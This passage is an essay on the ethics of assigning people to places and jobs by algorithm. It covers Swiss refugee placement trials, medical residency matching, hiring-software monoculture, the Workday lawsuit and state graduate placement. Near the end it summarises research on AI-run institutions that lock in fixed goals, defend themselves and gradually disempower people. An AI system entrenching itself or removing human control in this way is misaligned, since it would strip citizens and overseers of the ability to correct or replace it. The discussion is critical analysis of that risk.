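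Cohen ruled out force for several reasons. People would hide their talents and planners would lack information, though better prediction might reduce both problems. He also objected that the state would have to learn and exploit intimate facts about what pleases and bores people. Otsuka (2008), in *Freedom of occupational choice*, argues that this invasiveness does not capture what is repugnant about conscripting people into jobs, and that a right of self-ownership explains it better. Ana's case supports Otsuka, because part of her complaint is that the planner did not look into her likes and dislikes at all.

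Lucas Stanczyk argued in 2012 that justice sometimes permits compulsion. Berkey (2026), in *Productive Justice*, illustrates Stanczyk's argument with a poor region where people cannot get basic medical care. If no doctor does wrong by working elsewhere, and the state may not send anyone there, it is hard to explain why the lack of care is an injustice. Higher pay may not attract enough doctors, particularly to a poor country competing with richer ones. Stanczyk would let the state restrict doctors' emigration and cover their training costs in exchange for a period of compulsory service. He thinks this respects occupational freedom, since anyone who objects can choose another profession.

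Berkey replies that too many people might do so. In his example, a country needs to train 1,000 doctors a year, introduces two years of compulsory service and then trains only 800. It might have to conscript people into medical school to be sure of having enough doctors. Berkey therefore prefers the view that individuals can have a duty to do necessary work voluntarily.

His example shows that compulsory service may not work, but that does not make its terms unfair. A student comes close to consenting if she knows the terms before she enrols and has other careers open to her, but a doctor does not if her government imposes them after she has qualified. Stanczyk's argument also covers only work that meets basic needs, so it cannot justify making Ana a nurse just because total output would rise from 18 units to 21.

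### Sending refugees where they may find work

The Swiss migration authority assigns each asylum seeker to one of 26 cantons, normally more or less at random and in proportion to each canton's population. In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018) proposed using predictions instead. A model learns from earlier arrivals which kinds of people found work in each place, then predicts a newcomer's chance of finding a job in each one.

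The next step combines the predictions for each family. If two adults have 30 and 20 per cent chances of finding work in a town, and those chances are independent, the chance that at least one finds work is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44 per cent. Software then assigns families to places to make the average of these combined chances as high as possible within each place's capacity. On past data, the method was projected to raise employment from 34 to 48 per cent in the United States, measured 90 days after arrival, and from 15 to 26 per cent in Switzerland, measured in the third year.

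Those gains were predictions, and the 2018 paper called for a randomised trial. The Swiss authority ran one from January 2020 to June 2023. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, reports the results. A random draw decided whether each of 2,000 cases, mostly single adults, got the algorithm's recommendation or a randomly chosen canton. Both groups had the same quotas for each canton and nationality, so the algorithm could not send more people to places with more jobs. Placement officers could override either kind of recommendation but followed about 97 per cent of them.

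| | Random canton | Gain from the algorithm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months in work over three years | 22.3% | 2.2 points | 0.05 to 4.3 |
| Cases with an adult in work after three years | 47.7% | 5.2 points | 1.1 to 9.2 |

The first gain amounts to a little over three weeks of extra work per adult. For individuals, employment after three years rose by 4.6 percentage points, less than half the 11 points projected in 2018. Refugees placed in 2022 and 2023 gained more than those whose first years fell during the pandemic, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. They also built the tool, although they registered their main analysis before receiving the employment data, and neither officers nor refugees knew which procedure had determined the canton. The trial is good evidence that the algorithm does somewhat better than a random draw, and it is cheap to run,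 at an estimated 50 Swiss francs per adult.

Neither group had a say in where they were placed. Swiss officials consider refugees' wishes only in narrow cases, such as close family ties or health needs. A university ethics board waived informed consent to the research, because placement was routine and the analysis used administrative records. The waiver is easy to defend, since these refugees would have had no choice of canton without the trial either, but it covers only the research. Nobody had asked them to agree to the placement itself. In the control group, only 5.4 per cent of cases had a member who lived outside the first canton within three years, but the law restricts moves between cantons, so this does not show that the rest were content.

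Bansak and colleagues suggest that a refugee who did not know her own circumstances would have reason to prefer her employment prospects under the algorithm. This is a reasonable argument for choosing the algorithm over a random draw, but it does not show that she has consented. She may care more about living near a cousin, and the algorithm does not even maximise her own chance of finding work.

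Suppose Farah has a 60 per cent chance of finding work in Geneva and 50 per cent in Bern, while Goran has 50 per cent in Geneva and 20 per cent in Bern. Each canton has one place. Sending Farah to Geneva and Goran to Bern gives them an average chance of 40 per cent, and the reverse gives 50 per cent, so the software sends Farah to Bern. This may be a sensible policy, but officials could not honestly tell Farah that it was for her own good.

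### Asking refugees first

The 2018 paper suggested maximising a weighted average of predicted employment and refugees' preferences, but noted that nobody had systematic data on those preferences. A later system called RUTH collected refugees' preferences when matching Ukrainians with sponsors. *Optimizing Sponsored Humanitarian Parole* (2023) reports that the refugees' preferred locations varied. This makes asking more useful, because officials can satisfy many people if they do not all want the same city.

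Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller propose another combination in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (2019). Officials set a minimum for the average predicted outcome, and people then choose in turn from the options that still allow that minimum to be met. If Ana's planner required a total of at least 18 units, she could become a clerk, Ben could become a nurse and Cara could drive. If it required 19, only the planner's arrangement would qualify and nobody would have a choice. Officials who use this method should publish and defend the minimum, because it determines how much choice people have.

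American resettlement agencies also decide where refugees without family ties go, usually before they arrive and without interviewing them. One leading agency uses software called Annie Moore to suggest places. Ahani, Gölz and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* that their algorithm for the software achieves over 98 per cent of the employment possible with perfect hindsight, compared with under 90 per cent for methods that do not plan for later arrivals. A refugee in the United States can move away more easily than one in Switzerland. But if she leaves in the first 90 days, she may lose the help that comes with her placement, and she may not be able to manage without it in her first weeks.

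### The American residency match

Most new doctors in the United States get their first hospital posts through the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which uses a form of deferred acceptance. Applicants and hospital programmes rank each other. Under the NRMP's *Match Participation Agreement for Applicants* (2025), an applicant agrees to the terms by clicking "I Accept". She can change her list until a deadline, after which she cannot withdraw. According to *2026 Policy Highlights Programs* (2025), neither side may release the other from a match, and only the NRMP can grant a waiver. A clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Programs Clause in Contracts* refers to applicants barred for a year from starting another post after the NRMP has refused them a waiver.

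An applicant can leave out any programme she would hate to join, so she has agreed in advance to every post she could get in the match. Couples can link their lists so that they match only to pairs of programmes they have chosen together. Hospitals may not ask an applicant how she ranks them, which protects her from pressure. The binding result also protects her, because a hospital cannot drop her if it finds someone better.

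A medical graduate's consent to the matching procedure is weaker because she needs residency training to practise medicine, and most programmes recruit through the match. If she fears ending up without a post, she has reason to list posts she would dislike. She also has little chance to bargain over pay. In 2002 a group of doctors brought an antitrust suit claiming that the match held down their wages, but in 2004 Congress protected the match from such claims.

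She may also have a poor understanding of the agreement. Student Doctor Network's *Residency Applicants Beware! Make Sure You Understand the Match Participation Agreement* describes, without giving figures, a contract of more than 30 pages that many applicants never read. The contract also authorises the release of test scores and anonymised data, so an applicant accepts the data release, the procedure and the result with a single click. The NRMP could easily ask about the data separately, since it can match applicants without releasing anonymised records.

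The duties in the agreement last until the 45th day after training starts. A resident can leave after that, but she needs another programme to take her.

### Britain's random ranking

New doctors in the United Kingdom must complete the first year of the two-year Foundation Programme to gain full registration. The programme used to rank applicants by their performance at medical school and a test of judgment in workplace situations. *Time for preference-informed foundation allocation?* (2022) reported that students from ethnic minorities consistently scored lower on the test between 2013 and 2020, and argued that the ranking encouraged competition among students who would have to work as a team. The authorities consulted on the change to preference-informed allocation in early 2023 and announced it that June, according to the UK Foundation Programme Office's page *Preference Informed Allocation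 (PIA)*.

Since 2024 a computer has generated each applicant's rank, and UKFPO's *Allocation to a Foundation School* confirms that performance at medical school does not affect it. Applicants put all the regional foundation schools in order of preference. The computer goes through the applicants in rank order and gives each their first preference if that school still has room. On a second pass, it gives each remaining applicant the school highest on their list that still has places.

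Suppose Hugo, Isla and Jack have the top three ranks, in that order, and London, Yorkshire and Wales have one place each. Hugo and Isla both want London most, Jack wants Yorkshire most, and Isla's second choice is Yorkshire. On the first pass Hugo gets London and Jack gets Yorkshire, which leaves Isla with Wales. If the computer had placed each person before moving on to the next, Isla would have got Yorkshire. The two-pass method gives two people their first choice instead of one, but Isla would have got Yorkshire under it if she had falsely listed it as her first choice.

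The published figures do not distinguish applicants who got the school they wanted from those who chose a less preferred school because they thought they had a better chance of getting it. UKFPO's *2024 Foundation Programme Allocation* (2024) reports that 75 per cent of 9,702 applicants got their first preference, up from 71 per cent under the old ranking. According to UKFPO's *2025 Foundation Programme Allocation*, the share rose to 84 per cent of 10,634 applicants a year later, although the method had not changed. The number of places in popular regions may have changed, or applicants may have learned to avoid schools they were unlikely to get.

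Even so, about 1,700 people in 2025 did not get their first-choice school. In the *BMJ* article *New allocation system for foundation training leaves doctors demoralised* (2024), an applicant from the first year wrote about the powerlessness of trainees sent far from their families and friends. Random ranks treat everyone equally, but under the old ranking students could try to improve their position. Applicants in 2024 did not learn their rank until matching had finished in July, according to UKFPO's *UKFP 2024 Allocation Key Points* (2024).

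| | Refugees in Switzerland | American residents | British foundation doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | Automatic after seeking asylum | By contract, but needed to practise | By application, but needed for full registration |
| Ranking options | No | Yes, and may leave any out | Yes, but must include every school |
| Refusing a result | Only on narrow legal grounds | By leaving a post off the list; afterwards only with a waiver | By giving up the place and perhaps reapplying with a new rank |
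| Moving later | The law restricts it | After 45 days, if another programme has room | By transfer in limited circumstances, or after the programme |

The American applicant has the strongest claim to have consented to her result, although only she signs away the right to refuse it, because she could exclude posts beforehand, while the British applicant could only rank them last. Britain could let applicants leave out schools they would never attend, but some applicants would then have no place, and some regions might be short of doctors.

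### Whether a forecast can replace a choice

A newly arrived refugee may know little about Swiss cantons, and a steady job could give her more control over her life than an uninformed choice would. The trial offers some support for this, since after three years the algorithm's cases were about 4.5 percentage points more likely to include an adult with an open-ended contract. On Raz's account, a placement that nobody chose can therefore widen a person's later options.

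But the trial compared the algorithm with random assignment, so it cannot show that a forecast does better than a refugee's own choice. The software used each refugee's age, gender, marital status, family size, nationality, native language and date of arrival. It had no data on her education, previous work or whether she had learned French, all of which she would know herself. Earlier Swiss studies, which Bansak and colleagues cite, found that refugees placed on the side of the language border that matched their language were more than twice as likely to work in the first five years. Asking refugees where they want to live could therefore improve employment, even within the existing quotas. It could also reduce employment if they preferred to live near friends in a town with few jobs, but some might reasonably accept that trade-off.

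Defenders of assignment can reply that people with only poor choices aren't free either. Someone with rent to pay and one job offer has little control over her working life, even though nobody assigned her the job. This is a good objection to the idea that any choice at all makes a system free, but it doesn't show that an official may as well choose for her. She needs better options, just as the man in Raz's pit needs a way out rather than someone else to decide when he eats.

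Officials could instead show each refugee her predicted chance of work in every canton, explain what the software does not know about her, and then ask her to rank the cantons. A new trial could compare this with placement by the algorithm and placement by random draw. It would need about 1,600 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in employment after three years. At the pace of the first trial, Switzerland would take nearly eight years to enrol that many, so it would be better for several countries to run the trial together. The researchers should also ask refugees whether they would move if the law let them, because employment records cannot show that.

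## Whether a central allocator could be undone

Switzerland could go back next month to placing refugees by lot, because the officials, the quotas and the random draw all still exist. A central allocator that had assigned a whole country's jobs for thirty years might be much harder to abandon. Lock-in means that people can no longer change an arrangement without unacceptable losses, even if they want to. A government that keeps a scheme it could easily end is not locked in, although the people assigned may see little difference.

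### How an allocator could become permanent

A central allocator could become hard to remove partly because people would forget how to manage without it. Suppose an agency has 100 staff who match workers to jobs, and it stops replacing them when software takes over. If a tenth leave each year, about 35 remain after ten years, and none of them has placed anyone for a decade. Employers also forget how to hire. A hospital that has received its nurses from the allocator for thirty years has no recruiters, and most of its nurses have never applied for a job. People could relearn these skills, but they would make many bad placements while doing so.

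The allocator's own decisions can also become its training data. Suppose the software underestimates how well people from one mining town would do as clerks and makes them all drivers. They drive about as well as it predicted, so an audit that compares predictions with results finds nothing wrong. The records include nobody from the town working in an office, so a rival developer who trained a new model on them would have no evidence to correct the mistake.

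A third difficulty is the lack of a good comparison group. The Swiss trial could measure the algorithm's effect because it assigned half the cases to cantons at random. If one allocator places everybody, no such group exists. When output falls, the allocator's critics and defenders have no good evidence to settle whether the allocator or something else, such as a drought, is to blame. Other countries offer some comparison, but they differ in many other ways.

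The people who would object to the allocator depend on it for their living. A nurse who thinks of organising a petition against it knows that it will assign her next post, and that may deter her even if nobody threatens her. The engineers who know most about its faults are in the same position, and so are journalists if it assigns their jobs too. A secret ballot protects people when they vote, but not those who have to campaign in public first.

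None of these obstacles alone makes change impossible. Together they are more serious, because without a comparison group, the best evidence against the allocator would have to come from insiders, who have the most to lose. Private employers can end up in a similar position without any central authority if enough of them buy the same software.

### Five employers and one model

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, so that one error repeats everywhere. Suppose a suitable applicant applies to five employers, and each wrongly rejects her with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is:

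0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

If all five use one model, the chance of being wrongly rejected by all of them is 0.2. Among a million such applicants, independent errors would shut out 320 and the shared model would shut out 200,000. The average applicant gets one wrongful rejection in both cases, but the shared model concentrates the rejections on the same people.

Even a small overlap in employers' errors can shut out many more applicants. If the errors coincide completely for a tenth of applicants and are independent for the rest, about 2 per cent of applicants are shut out, which is still 63 times the figure when all errors are independent.

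Creel and Hellman (2022) explain in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* why this concentration is a moral problem. In their view, an arbitrary decision usually wrongs no one. An employer who rejects people for a silly reason does limited harm if other employers have different silly reasons. But when many employers use one algorithm, or several built from the same data, a person can lose a wide range of opportunities for no good reason. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes the shared model as a severe bottleneck and reports Creel and Hellman's view that such exclusion is unfair even when overall accuracy is high.

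Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that arithmetic of this kind leaves out the number of jobs. It assumes that each employer hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, so employers using independent models hire more people than employers sharing one. If five employers have one job each and ten people apply, five people will not get a job, whichever software the employers use. An applicant whom a shared model ranks second misses the first job but gets the next one.

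This is a good objection where places are limited, as they mostly are in hiring. It is weaker for benefits, because an agency is supposed to pay everyone who qualifies. If five agencies ran separate programmes but used the same faulty test of disability, a disabled person could lose all five payments without anyone else gaining them.

Even with a fixed number of jobs, the choice of software affects who gets them. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which every employer wants the best applicants but has only a noisy estimate of their quality. When many employers make separate estimates, a strong applicant needs only one of them to score her highly, and under fairly ordinary assumptions about the noise, nearly all the strongest applicants find work. When employers share one estimate, some strong applicants miss out and weaker ones take their places. So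 the applicant in the opening example is more likely to go without a job under a shared model, although someone else then gets the job.

Peng and Garg also find benefits in shared scoring. Anyone who scores well gets offers from every employer, so in their main model everyone who finds work gets their first choice. Sending out many applications also helps less, because each one leads to the same score. That is fairer to people who cannot spare the time or afford the fees.

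### Why employers would not leave by themselves

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers may keep using a shared model even if it makes hiring worse. They consider two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiters or a more accurate ranking that both can buy. Under certain conditions, each firm does better using the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither did.

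An invented example has this property. One strong applicant and two weak ones apply to two firms. A firm's own recruiters rank the strong applicant first 50 per cent of the time, second 25 per cent and last 25 per cent. The software ranks her first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Other firm uses its own recruiters | Other firm uses the software |
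|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own recruiters | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| This firm uses the software | 47.5% | 40.0% |

The software is the better choice in both columns, so both firms buy it and each has a 40 per cent chance. If neither had bought it, each would have had a 40.6 per cent chance. The software is more accurate than a recruiter, but when it ranks a weak applicant first, the second firm has only the same flawed ranking. If the firms used separate recruiters, the second recruiter would assess the strong applicant independently.

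The difference here is tiny, and other models are more reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it studies. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms do much better if they anticipate how their competitors will use the same scores, instead of all pursuing the same people. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many models into one, which could match or outperform the separate models, though they are unsure whether this is practical.

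A firm that gives up the software while its competitor keeps it reduces its own chance from 40 to 37.5 per cent. This drop can cause lock-in, because both firms might prefer a world without the software but neither can get there alone.

### Rejections across 156 employers

Researchers have begun to measure how often the same people get bad outcomes from every system that assesses them. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested models on standard datasets and found that training them on shared data reliably made outcomes more uniform. Results were mixed for models adapted from a common base, and depended on how developers adapted them.

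*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the vendor pymetrics covering about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database, then used the model to decide whether to recommend each applicant.

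On average, the models did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications. If each decision had been made independently at that rate, about 3 per cent of people who applied to four positions and about 0.02 per cent of those who applied to ten would have received no recommendation. The actual figures were 10 and 4 per cent. This comparison is crude because rejection rates differ between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for those differences and still found more shared rejection than chance would produce. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, which mostly did not share a vendor.

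Two features of the system help explain this. The vendor kept a person's game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly because she was ill carried those results into every application she made during that time. Also, 42 models each served more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies that shared a model got one assessment but thought she had two.

The records cannot show how many of these rejections were mistakes, because the researchers did not measure whether the games predict good work. People rejected by every model that assessed them may have been unsuited to those jobs. But when the researchers ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. In a more realistic simulation, people had to apply for 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions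 had been independent.

The training method also resembles the mining-town example. If an employer hires only people the model recommends, they become the current employees whose data the vendor uses to train the next version. A trait that the first version happened to penalise could then become rare in the workforce, and the training data would provide even less basis for the second version to favour it.

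### The lawsuit against Workday

The main legal test of shared hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruitment platform, and that all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, claiming that its software discriminates by race, age and disability. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that some rejections arrived within hours.

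Workday says that its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue, on the theory that employers had delegated to the software part of the job of rejecting applicants. She reasoned that if the software only sorted applicants by criteria an employer had chosen, Workday would be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet program.

In May 2025 Judge Lin let applicants over 40 receive notice of the age claim against Workday and join it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats Workday's recommendation system as a single policy affecting all of them, so one body of evidence could settle whether it disadvantages older people. Workday had objected that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period concerned, and that hundreds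 of millions of people might join. Lin answered that the alleged scale of the discrimination was no reason to withhold notice. The order rests on allegations, and she has not found that the software discriminates.

More than 15,000 people have joined the case. In June 2026 Lin rejected most of another request to dismiss claims. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, explains that people outside California may use that state's employment law because they allege that Workday designed and ran the software from its headquarters there. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent everyone the tools had screened, including people alleging discrimination by race, sex and disability. According to Duane Morris, they argue that Workday applied common screening logic across its customers.

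Workday responded on 10 November 2026 by asking Lin to refuse that request and break up the group of 15,000. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says that two different companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It says there is no evidence that the features scored most of the people who joined. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

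The comparison between employers is only weak evidence against the plaintiffs, because most applications fail whether or not the employer uses the features. If employers without the features rejected 98 per cent of applicants and employers with them rejected 99 per cent, the software would halve a person's chances, but people describing their own rejections would hardly notice the difference. Hiring rates by age at both kinds of employer would be far more useful. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data exchanged in the case does not include it.

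Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, its members can still sue separately, but few people will pay for an expert to examine software over one lost job. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, says there have been few such lawsuits so far, and that experts think many applicants do not know employers use these tools.

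The dispute also complicates the case against monoculture. If Workday is right that its customers use different features in different ways, they share a supplier more than a model, and one employer's error is less likely to be repeated at the next. But applicants would also find decisions harder to challenge, because the evidence would differ from one employer to the next. Hedden and Raghavan make the related argument for monoculture that investigators can find discrimination more easily when a single algorithm determines the results.

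### When states placed their graduates

Several countries have assigned jobs to graduates, though none has let an algorithm allocate all its jobs. From 1933 the Soviet Union required graduates to take posts chosen by the state. In students' last year, a committee matched the graduating class to a list of vacancies, which could be anywhere in the country. Graduates usually had to work for three or four years, and in return they got a guaranteed job, protection from dismissal and sometimes housing.

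Many students found ways around the committee. Some married a resident of Moscow or Leningrad, since officials tried not to separate couples. Others obtained a medical certificate or persuaded a factory to request them by name. Some never turned up for their assigned jobs, and a remote employer without housing might be glad to release them. The state gave managers more freedom in the late 1980s, and compulsory placement ended in most former Soviet republics after the country broke up in 1991.

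China began assigning graduates to workplaces in the 1950s. Leaving was difficult because the workplace often provided housing and medical care, and moving to another city required official permission. Families used connections to get their children better posts. From 1985 the government gradually let students and employers choose each other, and by about 2000 most graduates found their own jobs. By then private and foreign companies were hiring, state firms were laying off workers, and universities were admitting far more students than officials could place.

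Belarus kept the Soviet system of placing graduates in jobs. Under its 2011 education code, graduates whose studies the state paid for normally owe two years of work. Those who refuse have to repay the cost of their education.

China is the best evidence that lock-in is not inevitable, because the party that built the system dismantled it over about fifteen years without a collapse. The Soviet case is less encouraging, since the system ended with the break-up of the state, which few people would consider acceptable. Belarus still places graduates, but its government could probably stop without much difficulty. It appears to keep the scheme because it prefers having teachers and doctors in places where few want to work.

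Three cases are too few to show how often lock-in happens, especially since one inherited its rules from another. These schemes were also much smaller than a central allocator: they covered graduates for a few years, while most other Soviet workers could change jobs after 1956. Managers still knew how to recruit, graduates could look forward to leaving, and officials could see how people fared in jobs they had chosen themselves. The schemes therefore lacked most of the conditions that would make an allocator permanent.

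### What advanced AI could remove

The placement schemes ended partly because they needed people to cooperate, since a village school got no benefit if its assigned teacher never arrived. Rulers also grew old, and their successors had other ideas. Some researchers think advanced AI could remove both limits.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work people do, could keep an institution's goals fixed for a very long time. Human institutions drift because their members die, forget and disagree. An institution run by AI could store a detailed statement of its goals, make exact copies and check them against each other for errors. It could also replace officials who might change their minds with AI systems that reliably pursue those goals. Finnveden and colleagues think such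 an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path that requires no such agreement. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the leverage that came with them. Each replacement may look sensible on its own, and those who hold back lose ground to competitors.

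This argument implies that a central allocator might end up distributing incomes instead of jobs. A Soviet graduate who skipped her assigned teaching post in 1970 left children without a teacher, so officials had a reason to offer her something better. If software can teach the class, officials lose little when a graduate stays away, and they have little reason to assign her the job at all. She would then depend on the allocator for her income more than any Soviet graduate did, and a strike would be useless.

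*AGI and Lock-in* mainly establishes that lasting lock-in is feasible and leaves open how likely it is. It assumes that developers can make AI systems reliably pursue a fixed goal. If they can't, the institution may drift from that goal, but this would not necessarily return control to people. The paper also assumes an overwhelming concentration of power, whereas a job allocator in a single country would face foreign rivals, and the country's citizens might see that people elsewhere lived better.

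It is also fair to reply to Kulveit and colleagues that citizens can get leverage from political rights as well as from labour. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies are careful not to cut their pensions, because they vote. But it is uncertain how long those rights would last if the state no longer needed its citizens. The example of pensioners doesn't settle this, because they have children who work and pay taxes, and they have never been the whole electorate.

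AI could also make an allocator easier to replace. If software can learn in a month how to place workers, a country no longer needs thirty years to rebuild its lost expertise. Citizens could use their own AI systems to look for faults in the official one. These tools would help replace forgotten skills, but would help much less with a lack of independent data, and not at all if people were too frightened to use what they found.

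### Expiry dates, exits and rivals

An expiry date would end the allocator's legal authority after, say, five years unless parliament renewed it. Supporters would then have to win a vote to keep the scheme, instead of opponents having to win one to end it. But an expiry date is credible only if another system is ready to take over, because parliament would probably renew the authority if letting it lapse meant that nobody could be assigned a job. The US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then extended them repeatedly before some lapsed in 2020.

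A right to leave, together with the benefit Ana would need to consent freely, would protect people straight away. If she resigned from nursing and found work outside the scheme, there would also be a record of how she did in a job the allocator had not chosen. The right does little good if outside employers hire based on the allocator's scores. It also helps people with scarce skills most, and the allocator's managers may want to restrict it once the best surgeons start leaving.

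With rival allocators, a person rejected by one could try another, and voters could compare their results. If three allocators each wrongly rejected a person with probability 0.2, independently, all three would do so with probability 0.008. Their errors may not be independent, however, since *Picking on the Same Person* suggests that three companies training on the same records would make many of the same mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result also implies that employers may all move to the most accurate allocator, so the government might have to limit that allocator's share. Hedden and Raghavan note that critics of monoculture have even proposed outlawing the dominance of one company's algorithm over a whole sector. Combining the rivals into one model could preserve their accuracy, but people would then have no other allocator to switch to.

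Keeping some people who can decide cases themselves seems to be the cheapest of these protections, and the others partly depend on it. The agency with 1,000 claims a day needed about 45 officials to decide them all by hand. It could choose 50 claims at random each day and have officials decide them without seeing the software's result. At twenty minutes a claim, this would take three officials. They would stay in practice, and their decisions would give the agency a comparison group and a set of records that the software had not shaped.

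Three officials could not run the agency if parliament switched the software off. But if each experienced official could train four newcomers a year, there would be 15 officials after one year and 75 after two, so two years' notice would be enough. The agency should also rehearse, for example by turning the software off in one district for a week each year and having officials decide every claim there. If the officials could not cope, parliament would find out while it still had time to hire more.
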